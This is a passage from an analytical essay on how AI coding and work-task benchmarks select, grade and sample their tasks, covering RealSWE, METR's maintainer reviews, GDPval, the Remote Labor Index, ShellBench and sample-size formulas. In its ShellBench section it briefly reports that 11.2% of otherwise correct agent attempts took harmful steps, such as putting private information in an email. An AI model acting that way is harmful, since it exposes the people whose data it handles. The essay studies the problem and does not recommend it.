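Comparing agents' results on long and short bug reports is a poor way to measure the effect of missing information. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents did best on the shortest descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, probably because short reports tend to describe simple bugs. Success fell as descriptions approached 500 tokens, then rose again for the longest ones, which often contain error logs and code. Benchmarks built from real coding sessions, such as CursorBench, have a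 similar problem, because their requests differ in the task as well as the wording.

Kim and colleagues therefore changed only each task's description and kept the code, tests and reference solution the same. They divided each original description into the types of information in the table, so that they could leave out any of them, and had a language model rewrite the text in a casual style. In the main experiment, 278 of the 381 tasks came with only a problem statement, and the other 103 also included some miscellaneous detail, to match the proportions in SWE-chat.

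One of the resulting requests is "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning the program printed. An agent has to work out whether the glossary should list the two spellings as separate terms or treat them as one.

All seven models solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests. The average drop was 6.4 percentage points, and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points).

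Kim and colleagues tested four of the models with one type of information removed at a time to find out which types mattered. Leaving out the desired behavior lowered success on bug fixes by 7.1 to 8.9 points, a significant drop for every model. Leaving out the reproduction steps, the environment and the miscellaneous details lowered it by only 1.8 points in total. Agents can run the code themselves, which may be why they had little need for reproduction steps. The casual style made no significant difference. For feature requests, the motivation helped on average, but the effect was clear for only one model.

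Agents may lose some of these points without making a mistake. The tests still check for the behavior the project's developers chose, even when the request no longer mentions it. An agent that makes a different but sensible choice fails, as it would on the scikit-learn task about the `copy` option. The developer who sent the request might have been happy with that choice or asked for a change in the next message.

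Kim and colleagues also report that MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is weak evidence because MiMo and Qwen were nearly tied both times. MiMo trailed by one point on the original descriptions and led by half a point on the realistic ones. The paper reports a significant shift of 3.7 points between the two, but that figure counts a task as solved only if the model solved it in at least two of three runs. The shift in the plain averages is 1.5 points.

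The seven models did not include the strongest ones available, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might be better at using the surrounding code to infer what the user wants, so the drop could be smaller for the agents people now use most.

### Which tasks RealSWE left out

RealSWE has its own selection effect. Kim and colleagues could remove a type of information only if the original description contained it, and 302 of the 1,229 descriptions had every type. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers filled in from the container used to run the task. They then dropped 22 of these 403 tasks because the model had made errors in sorting the text, which left 381 of the original 1,229.

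They compared the two groups in three ways. With the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks and 63.0% of the excluded ones. The reference solutions changed 134 lines on average in the selected tasks and 94 in the excluded ones. For the spread across projects, they calculated an effective number of projects:

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of tasks that come from project *i*. *N* is 2 if two projects supply half the tasks each, and about 1.2 if one supplies 90% and the other 10%. The effective number of projects was 13.9 for the selected tasks and 11.0 for the excluded tasks. The excluded figure is lower mainly because Django supplies 22.5% of those tasks. So the selected tasks are more varied than the rest, as well as harder and larger.

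This check is useful, but it doesn't cover what the study was measuring, how much agents' scores drop when a request gives less detail. About a quarter of the benchmark bug reports never stated the desired behavior, and removing it would leave those reports unchanged, so the average drop across all 1,229 tasks would probably be less than 6.4 points.

### Asking instead of guessing

Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked developers to clarify sparse requests. Developers instead corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Much of the clarification in these sessions therefore came after the agent had acted.

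Some questions come up only once the work is under way. Suppose an agent preparing a product launch learns that a supplier is running late. Somebody has to choose between postponing the launch and dropping a feature, and the user couldn't have settled this in the original request. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) focuses on such decisions, with 20 single tasks and 10 larger projects divided into 25 linked jobs. A second model monitors the working agent, pauses it when the user needs to decide something, asks the user one question and passes on the answer. Another language model plays the user from a fixed profile.

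Every working model with a complete result improved when GPT-5.6 Sol was the go-between. The gains ranged from 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100 on single tasks and from 12.5 to 28.2 on the projects. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 59.0 to 83.1 on the single tasks, with an average of only 0.7 questions per task.

Chen and Chen also measure how efficiently a go-between uses the person's attention, by dividing the gain by the number of questions. For Claude Opus 4.8 on single tasks, 24.1 points divided by 0.7 questions is about 34 points per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most efficient go-between on the projects, at about 41 points per question, but it asked so few questions that its total gain was 12.4 points, compared with 28.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

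These gains show that the missing decisions mattered, but not that agents need a go-between, because the working agent in the comparison runs had no way to reach the user. The gains would presumably be smaller on ordinary work, since Chen and Chen chose tasks that required a decision from the user, and part of the score depends on following that decision.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request for a new program and must ask all its questions before it starts work. A simulated client, who has the full requirements, answers them. The agent then writes the program without further help, and acceptance tests grade the result. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers questions about what the client wanted, which shows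 whether it understood the client's answers.

GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements and writing programs that passed every test in 67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 followed with 84.0% and 63%. Small misunderstandings may explain many of the failed programs. Each task has about five questions, and an agent with an independent 87.5% chance of getting each one right would get all five right only about half the time.

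GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because Li and colleagues also used it to extract the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers. The simulated client is also easier to work with than many real ones, since it knows everything it wants from the start. In the original conversations where requirements emerged later, 69.2% of them on average appeared in the first quarter of the recorded period. An agent that asked all its questions at the beginning could have missed some of the rest.

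Every question an agent asks also takes up the user's time. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise aims to make agents' questions about software tasks less of a burden on users.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Even when the request is clear, a project may reject a patch that passes its tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches closely and judged that none could be merged without changes.

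Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. Two had code quality problems, such as being hard to read or maintain, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each passing patch acceptable. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per issue.

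METR points out that its results may depend on which issues it chose. It used only issues whose fixes came with tests, and such issues may describe the work more clearly than most. Both projects also have strict standards for documentation and style, so a less demanding project might have accepted more of the patches.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from their projects. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They reviewed each patch as they normally would, except that METR told them to ignore missing tests.

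They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the models' scores:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24.2 points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, they averaged 34.9 points lower. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

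METR's margins of error do not include the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With only 47 human fixes in the sample, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A model with 34% of its work accepted would then have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, since these were already part of their projects.

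The maintainers rejected some patches for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking code elsewhere in the project. Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

METR's study measures how often a model's first draft was good enough to merge. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style, and newer models may do better.

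### "Solved" issues that were not solved

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for faults by running more tests on 877 patches, produced by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so the researchers first ran all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

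They then had a language model write new tests designed to pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developers' fix, or the reverse, which would show that the two behave differently. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to guard against unstable tests, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches concerns SymPy, whose code for creating a point is supposed to reject imaginary coordinates. When a certain setting was off, it also rejected ordinary ones. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so the code then accepted both ordinary and imaginary coordinates. The project's tests did not catch this.

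A patch can behave differently from the developers' patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue did not specify the behavior where the two patches differed. In one of these 51 cases, both patches made it possible to save a Matplotlib figure to a file, but they differed on whether part of the figure would still be available after loading it again.

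Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 definite mistakes that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. Counting those patches as correct would have raised the agents' scores by about six points. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The true figure is hard to determine because many of the requests were incomplete. More tests would not help unless somebody first decided what the program should do.

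These hidden differences may also affect comparisons between agents. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on the benchmark, but by only 2.2 points after the researchers removed every patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix.

Tests can also fail patches that work. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, had three models attempt 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each and examined all 243 failures. They judged that in 40 of them, or 16.5%, the tests had rejected a sound patch. In one Django task, an agent passed an option to Python as two pieces of text, while the developers had joined them into one. Python accepts both forms, but the test accepted only the developers' version. OpenAI explains that such tests can be too strict because developers write them to confirm one particular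 change and don't need to allow for other ways of making it.

Counting those 40 attempts as successes would raise the models' combined score from 73.0% to 77.4%. This error is similar in size to the one Wang and colleagues found in the other direction, so the two may partly cancel. But they came from different agents and tasks, and there's no reason to expect them to balance for any particular agent. METR found fewer wrongly rejected patches. When its maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues, though METR had not chosen the set at random.

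### Why builders still rely on tests

Benchmark builders have good practical reasons to grade with tests. Once someone has written a test, anyone can run it on a new agent in minutes without a reviewer. Agents tested a year apart face the same standard, and a developer who doubts a result can rerun the test. Maintainers have little time to review patches, and each new set would need another round of reviews.

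People also disagree about what is acceptable. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. OpenAI's annotators often disagreed about whether a SWE-bench task was fair.

But strict reviewing doesn't explain METR's main result. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. The human fixes averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. When METR repeated its analysis with a lower standard, counting any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

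Errors in a test also recur every time it runs. If a test doesn't check for a side effect, it will miss that side effect in every agent's patch. When two maintainers disagree about a patch, their disagreement at least shows that the judgment is uncertain.

Programs can check some of the qualities that ordinary tests miss, including formatting and certain security faults. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers saved after their sessions. It found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in code written almost entirely by an agent as in code that people had written themselves. Developers may give agents different kinds of work from the kinds they keep, so the gap may not be due to the agents alone. A benchmark builder could easily add such a scan.

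It is much harder for a program or an expert to measure how easy a patch is to maintain, because that depends on what happens when someone has to change the code months later. The maintainers in METR's study only had to say whether they would merge each patch, so nobody knows which accepted patches would have caused trouble afterwards.

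## Benchmarks that draw on real use and real jobs

Some benchmark builders start from the work that people do or hand to agents, rather than from a set of fixes or answers. They go through lists of occupations, buy finished jobs from freelancers, or study logs of requests. The resulting tasks are much more varied than GitHub issues, but builders rarely choose them at random, and nearly all the tasks still have a known solution.

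### What 43 benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labor market. It used a government database that groups 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as legal work and management. GPT-5 read each task's instruction and the list of categories, then picked every category that fit, so one task could count toward several job families.

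The benchmarks concentrate heavily on the computer and mathematical family, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Other families get very little attention, even where most of the work happens on a computer:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

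Management stands out even more when Wang and colleagues count wages instead of workers, because managers earn a large share of all wages. The benchmarks also favour getting information and working with computers, which make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to builders' preference for work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check.

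The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-5 labelled only 10,288 of the tasks, because the researchers stopped sampling a benchmark once new tasks added few new categories. WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, and WebArena, with 812, each contributed 300. The labels also involve some judgment. The paper describes its human check in two slightly different ways, with agreement between 89% and 93%. Some disagreements were over tasks such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or programming.

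Employment is also only one possible target for a benchmark's mix of tasks. A software company that uses agents to write code has no reason to want a benchmark that matches the whole labor market. And a job family's size doesn't measure how much of its work people would want to give to an agent. But anyone who wants to make claims about jobs in general can't fix the imbalance by reweighting the existing tasks. Legal work accounts for about 60 of the 19,179 examples in the comparison, so those few examples would determine the result for the whole profession.

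### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks. Its public tasks touch 47.8% of the categories in the job comparison, while SWE-bench touches 13.0%. To build GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From these sectors they chose 44 mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector.

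An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. Some of the 44 occupations may therefore involve a large amount of physical work that the benchmark leaves out.

Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often some files, and the professional's own finished product. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a possible client. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

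The rule for choosing occupations is explicit, so another team could repeat it, but there is no similar rule for choosing tasks within an occupation. An accountant asked for a good example of her work will probably think of an audit that went well before a week spent chasing missing receipts. Each occupation also has the same number of tasks, so an occupation with two million workers counts as much in the average as one with 200,000.

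Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out physical work, work that depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge, work with personal data or a company's own software, and work that requires talking to other people. The remaining tasks come with full instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

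Experts in the occupation compare the model's product with the professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Because grading doesn't depend on a program, the benchmark can include work whose quality is partly a matter of taste, such as a slide deck. However, two experts agree only 71% of the time, and each comparison takes over an hour.

Work that loses such a comparison can also still be usable. When other experts reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses, they rated the model's work better than the professional's about 23% of the time and bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. So a model that loses half of its comparisons may still produce usable work well over half of the time.

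### Buying finished jobs from freelancers

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They removed categories that need physical labor, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. That left 43 categories.

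The researchers advertised in each category and bought past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 per project. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, covering 23 of the 64 categories. Some of the 240 came from outside Upwork, including work whose creators the researchers contacted directly. The researchers rejected projects that required contact with other people or produced files they couldn't display. If a brief or an input file was incomplete, they asked the freelancer for the missing material.

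These jobs take a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633. In one, the agent has to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

Mazeika and colleagues compared their projects with a random sample of Upwork jobs, and the completion times matched. Most benchmark builders do less, but matching times don't show that the work is similar, since jobs that take equally long can involve very different tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) say in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, that the need to judge results by eye skews the benchmark towards multimedia.

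The animation projects probably lower the scores, because current agents are better at code and text. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard, and in February 2026 the best score was only 4%. Brand and Burnham add that the agents may have lacked suitable software, since programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used.

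OpenAI's SWE-Lancer also uses jobs from Upwork, but only software jobs. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has more than 1,400 tasks, with payments totaling over $1 million. In some, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature, and the result is graded by tests that engineers have checked three times. In others, the agent acts as a manager choosing among several technical proposals, and it passes if it picks the same one as the original manager.

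The management tasks test choosing between plans, a real part of software work that ordinary coding benchmarks leave out. But the manager's choice only shows which proposal was chosen, and another that nobody tried might have worked just as well. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, but these scores are too old to indicate what agents can do now.

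### Projects staged or submitted by professionals

Client work is confidential in many professions, so benchmark builders can't simply buy it. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the recruitment company Mercor instead put investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers into teams and had them spend five to ten days on an invented assignment. Each person had a role, and one played the client. The teams' emails, spreadsheets and reports became the agent's working environment. The 33 projects averaged 166 files each.

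The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do with those files. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from a financial model and earnings from a dated report. The professionals wrote a correct answer for every task, and a language model grades each agent's answer against a list of requirements. To check that the tasks could be completed, other experts did 96 of them from scratch and found minor faults in 10%.

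Vidgen and colleagues had also surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time. Core work, such as building financial models, took up 47% of it. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. The benchmark's tasks come from the core work, so they leave out more than half of the working week.

Task writers could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to make them harder. This may have put those three models at a disadvantage, as happened with the filtering panels described earlier. They scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. The two models that beat them, Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%), had not been available to the writers. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, so its lead is less surprising than that of Gemini 3 Flash, which beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash was also the grader, but a check against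 human grades found no sign of bias towards its own answers.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers many more professions. It divides digital work into 55 fields and includes 1,490 tasks, with at least one from every field. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers checked each submission, and engineers turned the accepted ones into tasks that could run on a virtual machine. At publication, 323 of the tasks were still waiting for the final check.

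The submission rules exclude some of the work people do in real jobs. The researchers reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to check the result. They suggest asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. But people who want a game made usually want a new one. The rules also exclude jobs that an expert could finish too quickly, such as applying a colour filter to a video.

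The best agent in the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. This appears to be the result behind the PYMNTS headline about agents failing three out of four real job tasks. The score depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Codex passed 38.1% of the tasks that Sun and colleagues consider within reach of current agents, but none of the 38 hardest. It would presumably have scored higher if the benchmark had included more of the quick jobs that its rules exclude.

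### Why finished work is solvable work

A project can't enter any of these collections until somebody has produced a result. Suppose a freelance designer takes on 20 jobs in a year and finishes 16. Two clients cancel, one never decides what he wants, and one asks for a print-quality poster from a photograph that is far too small. She has 16 projects to sell to a benchmark builder, and she will probably pick one she is proud of. The agent is therefore not tested on requests like the poster, which can't be met with the material the client supplied.

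So, like scraped GitHub issues, these projects can't show whether an agent notices that a job is impossible or that the client needs to make a decision first. They also include only work that clients considered worth paying for, which leaves out many small chores that are part of a salaried job and never priced separately.

But a task that people have already solved can still be hard for an agent. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, while the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional's work 74% of the time. Both benchmarks use work that professionals can do, so the gap presumably comes from differences in the type and length of the work, the agents' software and the grading standards. Selecting for solvable work affects which abilities a benchmark can test, but its difficulty depends on other choices.

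Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in February 2026 and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that an agent can fully automate a job. The agent gets one fixed prompt, works alone and hands in one result. The brief doesn't change halfway through, and the agent doesn't have to consider company strategy or an earlier disagreement with the client. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, which makes it somewhat more realistic.

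Brand and Burnham still expect agents with better scores to be more useful. They think that if agents reached top scores on these benchmarks, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, much as programmers already do. This seems reasonable, since a consultant whose agent can complete any well-described two-hour task has gained a lot, but someone still has to divide the project into those tasks.

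Newer benchmarks try to restore some of the interaction. *DeliverBench* (2026) collects records of professional projects that lasted weeks or months, including the feedback people gave. It rebuilds each project as a series of stages, during which the agent can receive information and comments from simulated colleagues or clients. But experts must confirm that the agent can answer each subtask from the material it can see at that point. If they find a gap in the evidence, the task is repaired or dropped. The benchmark therefore tests agents on longer projects, but not on projects where the information they need doesn't exist.

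### From ten million requests to 100 tasks

ShellBench, which the nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released in November 2026, starts from a log of tasks that people have given to agents. Lists of occupations, by contrast, describe what people do at work, including many tasks they would never give to an agent.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, had 10,456,576 requests that people had made to personal AI assistants. They turned these into tasks in several steps:

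1. A program grouped the requests by similarity, and the researchers took the 250 largest groups.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each group and judged whether they belonged together. This left 233 groups.
3. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a short description of a typical situation for each group.
4. Developers invented a user's files and apps to fit a description, then wrote a task and a way of grading it.
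5. Automated checks, including trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, assessed whether the task was fair and hard enough.
6. Two senior reviewers each had to accept the finished task.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presents the resulting 100 tasks as a measure of "the everyday work people actually delegate" to agents. The log of ten million requests is a better starting point than a developer's imagination, but the tasks are only modelled on the log, not randomly drawn from it. No user made the requests that the agent receives or owns the files it works with.

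Several steps can also shift the mix of tasks. Unusual requests don't form large groups, so they could not be included, though there may be many of them in total. A task based on a group of 500,000 requests would count as much in the score as one based on 5,000. The users had agreed to let their requests be used for research and had been asked not to reveal private information, so errands involving health or money may be rarer than in ordinary use. The difficulty check presumably removed some routine requests too, since Koc told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that the team wanted "a good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals".

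One task shows how much a developer's choices can affect the score. The agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. One place is open according to an old listing, but an email shows it is booked for a private event. The request also requires the agent to name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. In 518 of the failed attempts, the agent's only mistake was not naming the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

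Of the 100 tasks, 77 require the agent to name sources, which is useful when someone has to check its work. Probably fewer than three quarters of people's everyday requests include such a requirement.

In the December 2026 version of the results, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. The average across 19 models was 42.9%. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, so a user who relied on it for the same weekly errand would see a fair number of failures.

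ShellBench also checks for harmful or prohibited steps, such as including private information in an email reply. Of the 40,871 attempts that got everything else right, 11.2% failed at least one of these safety checks and would have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the work was correct.

GPT-6.1 Sol had an unusual number of roles. It sorted the groups, wrote the descriptions, took part in the trial runs, graded 90 of the 100 tasks and came third in the ranking. Grading its own work could raise its score, but the trial runs could lower it by removing easy tasks, so the net effect is hard to guess. When people repeated 278 of its grading decisions, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, which suggests it is a rather strict grader. Even occasional mistakes matter because one failed requirement fails the whole task. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of requirements,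 a perfect answer to a task with eight requirements would fail about 15% of the time.

### How close these benchmarks come to a random draw

The main benchmarks in this group compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Frame | Random draw? | Known solution required? | Who grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Digital work in 44 US occupations | No, professionals choose examples | Yes, the professional's own product | Experts in the occupation |
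| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly from Upwork | No, freelancers offer past work | Yes, the finished project | Trained evaluators |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid software jobs on Upwork | No | Yes, the completed job or the manager's choice | Tests, or a match with the manager's choice |
| APEX-Agents | Staged projects in banking, consulting and law | No, professionals write tasks | Yes, a written answer | A language model |
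| Agents' Last Exam | Projects in 55 fields of digital work | No, experts submit or write tasks | Yes, a reference result or rubric | Mostly programs |
| ShellBench | The largest groups of requests to personal assistants | No, developers write tasks | Yes, a reference answer | A language model for 90 tasks, tests for 10 |

*RealClawBench* comes closer to a random draw. Lv, Tan and colleagues (2026) made its 281 tasks from real sessions in which developers used OpenClaw, the foundation's agent software, and tried to keep the same mix as in the full log. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks.

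To check the mix, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions, *P* and *Q*:

divergence = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2

Here *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of proportions is spread. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 if the sets of proportions are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Lv and colleagues report a maximum of 0.0448.

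That is low, but it still allows a noticeable shift. If half of the sessions in a log were about fixing bugs, 74% of a benchmark's tasks could be bug fixes without the value exceeding 0.0448. A matching mix also doesn't guarantee that the tasks within each category are typical. A builder can keep the share of bug fixes at half and still include only the bugs that are easy to reproduce. Some selection of this kind is likely in RealClawBench, since every task has to run as a test.

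Companies that run agents are in the best position to draw tasks from logs, because they can see all of their users' requests. CursorBench, for example, consists of tasks from real coding sessions. For a company choosing a model for its product, its own traffic is very close to the target population. But outsiders usually can't check how the company selected the tasks. Koc and colleagues, for example, cannot publish their ten million requests, or even summary statistics about them, for privacy reasons. Outsiders can inspect public collections such as SWE-chat, but these cover only the developers who agree to take part.

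Logs also leave out some tasks, because people tend to ask for what they think an agent can do. Someone whose agent has botched two travel bookings will probably make the third herself, so it won't appear in the log. A benchmark drawn from that log would contain fewer of the tasks that agents do badly.

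## What sampling tasks independently would require

Independent task sampling means drawing tasks without regard to whether anyone has a solution, a program can grade them or models pass them. Hardly any benchmarks built from real work draw their tasks at random, and random sampling is also unusual among language model benchmarks in general. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Yet the statistics often assume random sampling. For instance, METR's time horizons need tasks "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution", according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

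### One month of issues

Suppose a builder wants to claim that an agent correctly handles the issues people file at 200 open-source projects, which together receive 6,000 issues in one month. (These figures are invented.) A design for testing this claim has seven steps.

1. Fix the population. Before reading any issue, the builder writes down the projects, the month and what counts as an issue. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) recommends something similar for benchmarks based on coding sessions. The builder should name the users, the product, the filter for sessions and the period, and give the date, because usage changes as products and models change.
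2. List it. The builder downloads every issue from that month, including duplicates, questions and complaints. This list is the sampling frame. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (2026) separates generalizing from a sample to its frame, where statistics help, from generalizing beyond the frame, which takes a separate argument. A random draw supports claims about these 200 projects, but not about Maria's invoicing program, which isn't on the list.
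3. Draw at random, before anyone looks for a solution. The builder publishes the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) so that others can repeat the draw.
4. Keep every task drawn. If the program won't install or nobody understands the report, the issue still counts. Swapping it for a more convenient one would bring the old filters back.
5. Record the right outcome before any agent runs. People who know the project write down whether the agent should fix the problem, ask a question, decline or change nothing. They can accept more than one outcome. For Maria's crash, "ask" might be right, because one month after 31 January could mean two different dates.
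6. Grade blind. The graders don't know which agent, or which person, produced the work.
7. Report undecided tasks as a range. Suppose people settle on the right outcome for 355 of 385 issues, and the agent gets 210 of those right. Its score is between 54.5% (210 of 385) and 62.3% (240 of 385), before allowing for chance in the draw.

SWE-bench started from merged fixes and made tasks from the issues they resolved. Sampling tasks independently would require choosing the issues first and keeping each one whether or not it led to a merged fix.

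The builder also has to decide whether the claim is about a typical issue or a typical project. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that users opened 3,103 issues at OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in January 2026 alone. One project of that size would supply about half of the 6,000 issues. A builder who cares about typical projects would draw the projects first and then some issues from each.

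### How many tasks it takes

For a pass rate *p* and a 95% margin of error *e*, a simple random sample needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, which is the worst case, a margin of five percentage points takes about 385 tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 1,540. The size of the population hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 385 tasks would do nearly as well for six million issues as for 6,000.

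Setting up a project takes work, so most builders would rather take ten issues from each of a few dozen projects than one from each of several hundred. But an agent that copes well with one project's code will tend to pass several of its issues, so each extra issue adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks per project and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a project. With ten tasks per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the builder needs about 730 tasks from 73 projects. SWE-bench averages 191 tasks per project, so the same correlation would give a factor of about 20. For a claim about projects in general, its 2,294 tasks would then provide no more evidence than about 115 independent ones, even if its builders had drawn the twelve projects at random.

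A plain random sample also contains few examples of rare requests. If 5% of issues ask for something impossible, a sample of 385 would include only about 19 of them, and the agent's success rate on them would have a margin of error of about 22 points. The builder can draw extra issues of this kind and then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 issues look impossible at first reading. The builder draws 100 of these (one in three) and 285 of the other 5,700 (one in twenty). The agent handles 40 of the 100 and 171 of the 285 correctly. Each of the 40 successes counts three times and each of the 171 counts twenty times, for a total of 3,540 out of 6,000, or 59%. The unweighted figure would be 54.8%. The margin of error for the rare group falls to about 10 points, while the overall margin rises only from 5 to about 5.5.

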